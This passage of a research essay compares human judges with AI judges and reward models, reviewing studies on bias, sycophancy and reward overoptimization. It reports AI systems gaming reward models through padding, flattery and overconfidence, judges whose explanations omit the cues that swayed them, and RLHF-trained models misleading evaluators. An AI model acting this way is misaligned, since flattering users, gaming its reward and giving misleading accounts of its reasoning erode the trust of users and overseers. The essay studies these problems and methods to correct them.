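Each comparison also rests on a single case. Running a model on it thousands of times only makes the estimate for that case more precise. The human studies were public before the models came out, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. This matters most for GPT-5, because a description of the accident experiment could reveal which answer counts as correct. Prior exposure is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's results. If GPT-4o had used the published findings, it should have predicted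 that a panel of judges would respond to sympathy, and it didn't.

### Law or justice, as instructed

GPT-4o might have followed precedent because the prompt made law the criterion, or it might have done so under any instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* by changing the instructions. They ran six experiments, collecting about 50,000 decisions on short fictional cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

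The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasoning, when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. People balanced law and justice. This is better evidence than either single-case experiment that a criterion in the prompt controls the verdict, because the same models moved in opposite directions when the criterion changed.

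Asking the models to predict judges' decisions, or to consider sympathy for a party, made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

Posner attributes the formalism to models learning from the "official story" of law. He argued in a lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that judicial opinions contain formal reasoning but not the motives behind decisions. The war-crimes experiment supports his claim about motives. The defendant's characteristics swayed the judges, but their written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned those characteristics. A model that learned to judge from such opinions would learn that precedent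 is what matters. Posner's explanation is incomplete because opinions also report the facts and the outcome. A model could in principle learn from these that sympathetic defendants do better, as models trained only to predict outcomes might.

### Mistakes or good judgement

Posner and Saran argue that the human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, since people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, highlights their further argument that GPT-4o decided much as law students do, so anyone who thinks professional judges are better than students must also think they are better than GPT-4o.

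The comparison with students is weak. Experienced judges may be better than students overall, because they know how trials work and when a witness is lying, and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. The argument about bad results is stronger, but the war-crimes experiment gives it little support, because it showed only that judges treated two defendants differently for legally irrelevant reasons. To show that judges were using good judgement, researchers would need to compare cases in which following the rule leads to an injustice with cases in which it doesn't, and find that judges depart from the rule mainly when following it would be unjust.

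The accident case may suit the argument better, because a judge who avoids a cap on damages may think it unfair to leave an injured person partly uncompensated. Posner and Saran also accept that under an open standard, what they count as an error may be a legitimate use of discretion. Pruss and Allen go further in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), arguing that applying legal terms always involves value judgements. If they are right, a model that appears only to follow the text has made such judgements too.

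This dispute is about whether judges should always follow the stated criteria. It doesn't change the finding that the models followed them more closely in these cases.

### Irrelevant facts that do change rulings

Other experiments have found that irrelevant facts do sway AI judges. The largest, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), used 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts identified 65 kinds of detail that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. The team changed one detail at a time and asked 16 language models to sentence the defendant. They left out cases where the law made the detail relevant, such as bribery cases when the detail was the defendant's occupation.

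Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average, even with the models' randomness set to its minimum. Some of these changes may still have been random, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether each detail shifted sentences in a consistent direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model. At the looser of their two thresholds, chance would produce about ten significant results. In the main test, 14 of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

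Many of the shifts resembled biases that earlier research had found in human judges. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and where household registration mattered, people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased, as would be expected if they had learned more from real judgments and inherited the judges' reliance on these cues. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they must have learned some of their biases from other sources.

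The level of the court had one of the strongest effects. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with long sentences. This would be proxy reliance, and it is a mistake here because changing the name of the court does not change the facts of the crime.

These results show that irrelevant details matter, but they are weaker evidence of how much, because with about a thousand documents per comparison, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The models also missed the real sentence by 65 months on average, mostly by being too harsh, so "more accurate" predictions could still be far off.

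Models acting as jurors have also been strict about evidence and influenced by who the parties are. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. Like people, they were biased against white defendants. The models also judged guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which made little difference to people.

AI judges can be consistent and still biased. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. That average includes any bias that most of the judges share.

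### Grading answers under written criteria

Most AI judges assess answers from other models rather than legal cases, and the results for that task are less favourable. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs of rewritten answers to reward models and to three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompted judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it at close to the human rate, so prompting a model to act as a judge did not protect against flattery. Disagreement among the human participants can't explain why the prompted judges favoured sycophantic answers so strongly.

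More detailed instructions change AI judges' verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and replacing one model with another changed it by up to 56.1 points. These choices rarely affected accuracy, so the stricter judges must have rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The judges responded to the instructions without getting better at applying the criterion.

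One reason may be that a written criterion doesn't tell a judge how to recognise what it describes. A prompt can require accuracy, but a model that can't check the facts still has to rely on cues in the text. One such cue can be an answer's use of wording from the criteria. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a study of AI judges for investment advice, cites earlier research in which judges rewarded text that imitated the rubric, as well as longer and more confident text, whether or not the underlying judgement was sound. An answer labelled a "clear, balanced assessment of risk" may therefore score well on clarity and balance even if it is neither clear nor balanced.

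Developers often have the judge score each criterion separately before giving an overall verdict. They can then measure how much of the variation in the overall verdict these scores explain, as *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer et al., 2025) does. If the scores explain little, something other than the rubric is deciding the verdict, or the judge is combining the criteria in a complicated or erratic way.

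A high figure is harder to interpret. Suppose a judge gives longer answers higher scores for accuracy and clarity, then adds the two scores. The scores explain the verdict completely, but length has influenced both of them. A test therefore needs to check both whether the verdict follows from the scores and whether the scores move when one cue is changed.

AI judges also give conflicting verdicts on the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons with the models' randomness at a common setting and found that 13.6% of verdicts changed on average. If one answer in each pair is better under the criteria, at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so the error rate from this source alone is at least 6.8%. GPT-5, by contrast, had a perfect record in the accident case. Still, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found AI judges more consistent with themselves than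 human experts were, and far more so than crowdworkers. It also found that making scores reliable takes fewer resources by changing the rubric or the rating scale than by adding questions or judges, though researchers almost never try it.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

An AI judge usually gives reasons, and a developer might hope to find incidental cues by reading them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether this works. The researchers attached false labels giving each text's author and date to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt told the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to consider correctness and clarity and to explain their choice briefly.

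GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers in 72 pairs when the first was dated 2025 and the second 1950, but in only 42 when the dates were swapped. The team reports this as a shift of 30 points. This is a net figure, so more than 30 verdicts may have changed. Labelling an answer as written by an expert instead of an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. Gemini's verdicts shifted by 22 points between stories labelled as human-written and those labelled as AI-written.

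None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

An answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that can't verify the science could reasonably treat its age as a warning. That would be proxy reliance, and a judge explaining its verdict honestly would mention it. But concern about outdated science can't easily account for the stories, where GPT-4o still favoured the newer label by 16 points.

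*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, sex, ethnicity and education. The judges were mostly older models, so current ones may do better. The table gives some of the results, with shifts measured towards the newer, more educated or black author.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts | Explanations that mention the label |
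|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Date | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 | Education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3 | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 points | 46% |

The judges' explanations did not reliably show which cues affected their verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date in its explanations, though the date changed most of its verdicts on stories. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations of factual answers, but the label hardly affected its choices. Sex and ethnicity had little effect on any of the six judges.

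AI judges do mention some incidental cues when they explain their verdicts. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), judges said they favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not mention the effect of being told that an answer was a refined version. Judges may be more likely to mention cues that sound like good reasons, as citations do. If so, their explanations will tend to omit the other cues, which developers most need to know about.

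Human judges are no more open about what influenced their verdicts, as the written reasons in the war-crimes appeal showed. But a developer can swap the labels and run an AI judge again, so they don't have to rely on its explanation.

### Marking law exams

Professors grade exams with a marking scheme but have to judge open-ended essays, so the task falls somewhere between making a legal ruling and choosing the better chatbot answer. For the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner and professors from other law schools had a language model regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. The model's grades correlated highly with the professors'. In some cases, they agreed almost as closely as two sets of grades from a professor who grades the same exams twice.

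The more structured the rubric, the more closely the model matched the particular professor. In the war-crimes case, prompts had failed to bring GPT-4o close to the judges. The difference may lie in what people can write down. A professor can list the issues an essay should cover and the marks for each. The judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's characteristics, so nobody could have used those reasons to write a rubric that described how the judges behaved.

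A model's grades can correlate highly with a professor's without both following the rubric. If both give higher marks to fluent writing, the correlation rises whether or not fluency is a criterion. Correlation also doesn't measure overall severity, so a model could give every student a lower mark and still correlate perfectly with the professor. Posner doubts that an exam has one objective grade and thinks there is usually a range of reasonable ones. On that view, a model that disagrees with the professor isn't necessarily wrong.

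Posner expects AI grading to be more consistent and therefore fairer. It would remove some unfairness, such as when the first exam in a pile affects the grades of the next. But a grader that consistently favours a certain style would penalise the same students every time. Posner notes that researchers can test for such biases directly.

### Why the legal and grading results differ

AI judges did best in cases where the criterion identified one right answer. In Wyoming, for example, the place of the accident determines which law applies, regardless of any sympathy for the parties. A prison sentence can fall anywhere within a wide range, so an irrelevant detail can add a few months. A small influence is also easier to detect in a prison sentence than in an appeal, where a slight bias towards the defendant changes the outcome only if the decision was already close. Part of the contrast between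 the war-crimes appeal and the Chinese sentences may therefore come from how the researchers measured the outcome.

When no rule settles a question, a model can give the same answer every time without following any stated criterion. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other side could be fully compensated. Legal scholars have long disagreed about this. Their article for Vanderbilt Law School reports that GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys pushed some towards breach and others away from it. GPT-5 was as uniform here as in the accident case, but this time its answers reflected a view about contracts that the prompt had not supplied.

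The openness of the standard is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 was also always right under South Dakota's open standard. In the experiments with false labels, the average shift was larger for stories (about 23 points) than for factual answers (18 points), as expected if vague criteria leave more room for cues. But GPT-4o's preference for recent dates was stronger on the factual answers.

How prominent a cue is in the prompt may also matter. In the cases that set law against justice or sympathy, the conflict is easy to recognise, and law students learn early how to deal with it. A false date or the name of a court is a minor detail that a model may use without treating it as an issue in the case. Prominence can't explain everything, though, because a defendant's sex is a familiar source of bias and still affected sentencing in some of the Chinese cases.

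The studies also use different standards of success. The accident case compares AI judges with the law, and the sycophancy test compares them with people. The AI judges' preference for flattery clearly differs from people's judgments, but it breaks a stated criterion only if the guideline excludes flattery.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would not amount to judging, because it would rest on correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A developer who gives an AI judge only written criteria may find that it doesn't reproduce what labellers prefer. Training it on their verdicts would bring it closer to their preferences, but would also expose it to the incidental cues in those verdicts.

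## What the evidence about courts implies for preference learning

The evidence about courts suggests an argument against human feedback:

1. Judges have legal training and published rules, yet factors outside the law sway their verdicts.
2. Paid labellers have less training and weaker rules.
3. Labellers' verdicts therefore depend even more on things their guidelines don't count.
4. A reward model learns to predict those verdicts, so it inherits that dependence.

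The claim that factors outside the law sway judges holds only for some courts and some factors. Supreme Court justices divide along ideological lines when the law leaves them room to disagree. But in an experiment, sitting judges with opposing politics interpreted ambiguous statutes alike, and the best-known effects of hunger and heat on rulings shrank or disappeared when researchers re-examined them.

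Labellers have less training than judges, but their rules are not always vaguer. Anthropic let its crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions, but NVIDIA gave its labellers a rule for how to treat length when two answers are otherwise equal. That rule is more specific than a legal ban on agreements "in restraint of trade".

The same statute experiment gives some support to the idea that people with less training are more influenced by incidental cues, because members of the public did split along political lines. However, the researchers had chosen politically charged details, and someone comparing two explanations of photosynthesis has little reason to draw on their political views. The court evidence is therefore a reason to expect bias in labels on divisive subjects, but a poor guide to labels in general.

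A reward model can't reproduce an influence on its labellers that leaves no trace in its input, and it can rely on cues that they ignored, so its biases can differ from theirs. The biases it does inherit may not carry over to a chatbot trained against it. Buyl and colleagues ranked 21 principles by how often each prevailed when principles conflicted in the HH-RLHF data. The rankings for reward models ordered 14% to 28% of pairs of principles differently from the rankings for people. For two chatbots that the team trained against such reward models, the figures were 44% and 71%, about the same as before the training. The team asked the chatbots to choose between answers, so the result may not hold for the answers they write.

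### Where courts and labelling correspond

In preference learning, the make-up of the labeller pool corresponds to a judge's ideology. Presidents pick judges partly for their views. Developers also choose their labellers, and Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four selection criteria. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that a small group of labellers typically stands in for everyone who will use the chatbot.

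Courts also bar judges from hearing their own cases, but in Chatbot Arena the person who wrote the prompt picks the winning answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that this arrangement makes reward models more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that agrees with it. Voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than labellers in two other datasets did, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

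A panel of judges corresponds to several labellers comparing the same pair of answers, but labellers usually work alone, so they can't persuade one another or give way to avoid a dissent. A majority vote strengthens any preference they share. If each labeller independently has a 60% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers, a majority vote of three labellers will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine will choose it 73%.

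Choosing which pairs to label corresponds to the selection of disputes that reach court. Easy disputes tend to settle, which leaves courts with close ones. Developers can concentrate on close pairs, or drop them, as Zhang and colleagues did when they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than a set amount. The choice affects how important a cue appears. Suppose labellers' preference for longer answers adds 0.5 to the longer answer's Bradley–Terry score. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if the two answers are otherwise equal, but only from 95% to 97% if it already leads by 3. The same preference therefore changes far more verdicts on close pairs. Researchers can't easily observe disputes that settled, but a developer can have people label a random sample of pairs.

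Passing influences correspond to label noise. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the effect of noise by using a large reward model in place of people, which gave each answer a known "true" score. Added randomness then flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still got better at selecting good answers as the data grew, and the improvement followed nearly the same curve as without noise. A labeller's hunger should have a similar effect if it is unrelated to the answers. The experiment doesn't cover fatigue that makes people favour short answers, because that would push the labels in a consistent direction.

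### Reasons, appeals and numbers

Labellers seldom write reasons for their choices, nobody can appeal against those choices, and no opposing lawyer points out when the more polished answer contains an error. But one judge can send a defendant to jail, while a labeller usually supplies a small share of a large dataset.

Even in a large dataset, a small minority of consistent labels can teach a reward model an incidental cue if the other labels don't contradict it. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same answer without it. The reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time before the addition, 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), and 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. This is close to a worst case, because the rest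 of the data contained no lists and the two answers in each added pair differed only in format. An ordinary labeller's taste would be mixed up with real differences in quality.

### Optimisation against a flawed predictor

The comparison with courts does not hold when a developer uses predicted verdicts to train a chatbot or select its answers. A defendant can dress well for a bail hearing, but nobody produces thousands of versions of the defendant and keeps the one that a model predicts the judge would release. Developers do something similar with answers through reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model.

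A small weight on a cue can then have a large effect. In the earlier regression, labellers judged on merit alone, but the reward model read merit poorly and gave it a weight of 0.43, with 0.29 on the cue. Let m and c be the changes that training makes to merit and the cue, in standard deviations. Suppose the cost of each change grows with its square, and the cue costs a tenth as much to change as merit. Training then maximises

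t(0.43m + 0.29c) − m²/2 − c²/20,

where t is the optimisation pressure, meaning how much the score counts relative to the cost. With unrounded weights, the best choice is m = 0.43t and c = 2.86t. The cue moves about 6.7 times as far as merit, although its weight is smaller. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but Zhang and colleagues observe that a chatbot can usually change its format more easily than its quality.

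If people remain indifferent to the cue no matter how much there is, the chatbot still improves, but by less than half as much as the reward model predicts. Suppose instead that large amounts do harm, and that the cue lowers the true verdict by 0.02c², where c is the amount of the cue in standard deviations. At one standard deviation the loss is only 0.02, which would be hard to detect in ordinary training data.

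| Pressure t | Change in merit | Change in cue | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 8.6 | 3.0 | −0.18 |

As optimisation continues, the predicted gain keeps rising while the true gain peaks and then turns into a loss. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of people. They measured how far optimisation had moved the chatbot from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text. The true score first rose with roughly the square root of this divergence and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods such as DPO,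 which use no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent it.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of one that scores every answer too high by the same amount but still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. The danger comes from errors that favour something the chatbot can easily supply. In one case the paper cites, an automatic prompt change raised a score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

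Aouad and colleagues estimate how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Moving the chatbot further than about log M therefore brings little benefit and risks a decline. Because logarithms grow slowly, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, would raise the ceiling by only about 40% if the rule held exactly. The rule also assumes that the labels reflect true quality, apart from random noise. More data brings a reward model closer to its labellers but can't correct a taste they share.

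### What optimisation does to chatbots

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on data from which they had removed all bold text and lists. The model showed almost no preference for either, scoring the version with bold text higher 57.5% of the time and the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Yet when they used its scores to train a version of Llama 3, the chatbot used more of both. In a further experiment with deliberately biased reward models, methods that kept scoring the chatbot's newest answers increased its use of the formats more than a single round of training did.

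Optimisation doesn't amplify every cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models, and the Llama model's stated confidence and factual accuracy did not change. They then added a penalty for length. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 204, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure had moved from length to confidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning as complementary ways to raise a score.

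Shapira and colleagues measured both whether reward models favour sycophantic responses and how this affects behaviour. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made endorsement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

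Their theory shows how quickly the effect can grow. An idealised form of reinforcement learning weights each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a chatbot endorses a mistake 20% of the time, and endorsements always score one point more than corrections. It would endorse the mistake 40% of the time at a pressure of 1 and 83% at a pressure of 3. A chatbot that almost never endorsed the mistake at first would change much less at low pressure.

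The theory also explains why labellers' mild preference for agreeable answers need not produce a sycophantic chatbot. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward depends on the log-odds of each choice, which give strong preferences extra weight. If labellers choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine equally common comparisons and 2% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative. The reward model then favours correction on average, although labellers usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two datasets, but that rate alone is not enough to predict what a reward model will learn from them.

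The best-known evidence of persuasive but wrong answers is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Paid evaluators had three minutes to check each answer. After the model was trained using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, though accuracy had not improved. They accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%.

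In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The chatbot received a shortened version, which in 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three original set-ups.

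Despite its flaws, the experiment illustrates the regression. A reward model that can't check an answer has zero reliability for correctness, so it can reward only what sounds correct. But the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading answers when the reward model has the relevant facts.

### The hungry judge as an argument

Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to a common use of the hungry-judge study. When critics worry that algorithms in court may be biased, supporters reply that human judges are harsher before lunch. The economist Jennifer Doleac made this argument and also cited football results. Chatziathanasiou calls this "problem gerrymandering", drawing the boundaries of a problem to suit a solution one already favours. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have taken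 on new risks without fixing an existing problem. Exaggeration also damages trust in courts. Far-right populists in Germany cited the study to demand harsher sentences and less funding for judges, which they called a "diet".

Chatziathanasiou concludes that the evidence shows no hungry-judge effect. That conclusion is too strong, because the newer parole data also show a decline, though a smaller one. But the cause of this decline is unknown, so the objection to using the study to argue for AI still holds.

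The same caution applies to using court studies as evidence against human feedback. Chatziathanasiou regards the research on judges' ideology as robust, but that research mainly covers top courts, whose cases are unusually contested. Studies of preference labels measure the influence of length or flattery directly, so they should count for more than an analogy with judges.

Replacing human labellers with AI judges may not remove the problem. Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports feedback from explicit rules or other models, which would avoid labellers' biases. But prompted AI judges favour sycophantic answers more than people do, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 also had stronger preferences for formatting. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones when GPT-4 judged, compared with 7.6% and 4.5% when people judged. The answers came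 from different collections, so this contrast is rough.

### When the guideline is incomplete

Some departures from the guideline may reflect values that were never written into it, although the argument from courts treats every departure as a fault. Buyl and colleagues cite the Israeli judge Aharon Barak, who argued that a society can't attain the rule of law without some discretion. In their two datasets, the 21 principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs, and on others no principle favoured either answer. Someone still had to choose an answer in these pairs, and those choices contain information that the principles lack.

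When principles conflicted in the part of HH-RLHF about avoiding harm, labellers tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful or obedient. The focus on harm partly explains this ranking. Nobody had given it to them, but few people would call it bias.

Suppose a guideline asks only for accuracy and clarity, but when a user is bereaved, labellers consistently prefer a gentle answer to an equally accurate blunt one. Gentleness is then an incidental cue, but removing its influence would make the chatbot follow the guideline more closely and serve the user worse. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting for features such as length can similarly remove the part that carried information about quality.

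People can be consistently fooled by confident mistakes, so a consistent preference isn't necessarily a value. A better test is whether labellers and the guideline's authors still endorse the preference after someone points it out. They would probably still endorse a preference for gentleness, but they wouldn't endorse one for confident errors. The judges in the simulated war-crimes appeal may have left the defendant's character out of their written reasons because they knew they couldn't defend relying on it, or simply because they were following the conventions of legal writing.

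Even a value that labellers really hold can be a bad target for optimisation. Labellers may prefer the gentler of two ordinary answers, but that doesn't show how much gentleness is too much. A chatbot trained hard to raise its score may become much gentler than any answer the labellers saw. If labellers apply values that the guideline leaves out, that is a good reason to study what they favour and revise the guideline, but not to maximise whatever predicts their labels.

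## Ways to make a predictor follow the stated criteria

A developer who finds that a reward model rewards padding can collect different labels, change the training pairs, build the model differently or edit it after training. The best choice depends on why the model rewards padding.

### Asking labellers the right question

Suppose a landlord bans aggressive dogs and wants a model that detects violations in photographs. The landlord could ask people whether each dog looks aggressive, or whether it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people answer these two kinds of question differently, even though they seem equivalent. If the landlord reuses existing labels for whether a dog looks aggressive, the model will therefore judge violations differently from one trained on people's judgements of whether the rule was broken.

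This result is a reason not to build verdicts out of factual labels alone. If labellers mark only whether an answer contains errors, hedges or lists, a model trained on those labels may fail to predict which answer they would choose under the guideline. The result doesn't show which labels follow the rule better, because people who excuse a fierce-looking dog may be considering the purpose of the rule or may just be lenient.

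Even labels that answer the right question don't prevent proxy reliance, as the earlier regression showed.

### Pairs in which the cue loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models' reliance on the five cues in their study. They took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer showed a given cue. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the cue, for example by filling it with jargon, and the other answer remained the winner. The team then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

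Averaged over the five cues, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict with people fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

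The new pairs make this kind of overcorrection likely because the answer with the cue always loses. The model therefore learns to penalise the cue, even if the developer only wants the model to ignore it. A penalty makes sense for vagueness, which people dislike, but not for lists, which they often like. Before using this method, a developer needs to know how people respond to the cue and whether the model favours it too much or too little.

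### Pairs in which neither answer is better

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a cue, and each answer is equally likely to carry the label of winner. If the model scores the two answers m points apart, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)].

The loss is lowest when m is 0, at about 0.69, and rises to about 1.13 when m is 2. Training on ties therefore pulls the scores of equally good answers together, whichever one the model had favoured.

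A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, so Moya and colleagues looked for the most useful ties. They derived an estimate of how much each tie would reduce reliance on the cue, but calculating it for a large model takes a lot of computation. A rule that takes less is to score the answers in every tie with a model trained on the ordinary pairs, then keep the ties whose two scores differ most. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule that uses only these score differences does better on average, at least when the ties have a small total weight in training.

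Tests of the rule used a small Llama model, 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. In one task the model recommends a hotel, and the better hotel usually also has the advantage on irrelevant details such as lobby size. In the other it chooses between a safe and an unsafe answer, and the safe one usually contains more blue diamond emojis. The table shows the model's accuracy when the test data reverse these correlations.

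| Ties added to the training data | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the widest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotels was 30.5%. In the emoji task, ties lowered accuracy under the original correlations from 96.1% to 92.6% with the full pool. Some drop is to be expected as long as the correlation lasts.

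These results come from training a new model on the ordinary pairs and the ties together. Continuing to train the old model with all 2,000 ties reached only 80.2% accuracy on the hotels. That was an improvement, but the average squared gap between equally good hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8. Better accuracy on a reversed test therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the cue.

Ties are easy to make in these tasks because a program can delete an emoji or change the size of a lobby without affecting which answer is better. But cutting 200 words from an explanation is much more likely to change its quality. The developer also has to know which cue to vary. A method called RRM avoids this requirement by treating two answers written for other prompts as tied. However, such answers generally differ in more than incidental cues, so Moya and colleagues' theory doesn't cover them.

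### A reward made of written criteria

Adding pairs still leaves the reward model free to pick up any feature that predicts the labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, restrict the features instead. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A language model turned it into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The team used the 89 items that varied enough in its experiments or that it wanted to adjust. A language model scores each answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum,

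r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

where each s is the score on one item and each w is its weight.

To estimate the weights, the team gave a language model the full constitution and had it rank several answers to each prompt. They then fitted the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so this ranking has a probability of 0.49. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most likely.

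The team did this separately for three open models: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each model was given the criteria and scored and ranked its own answers, so the labels came from AI judges, not people.

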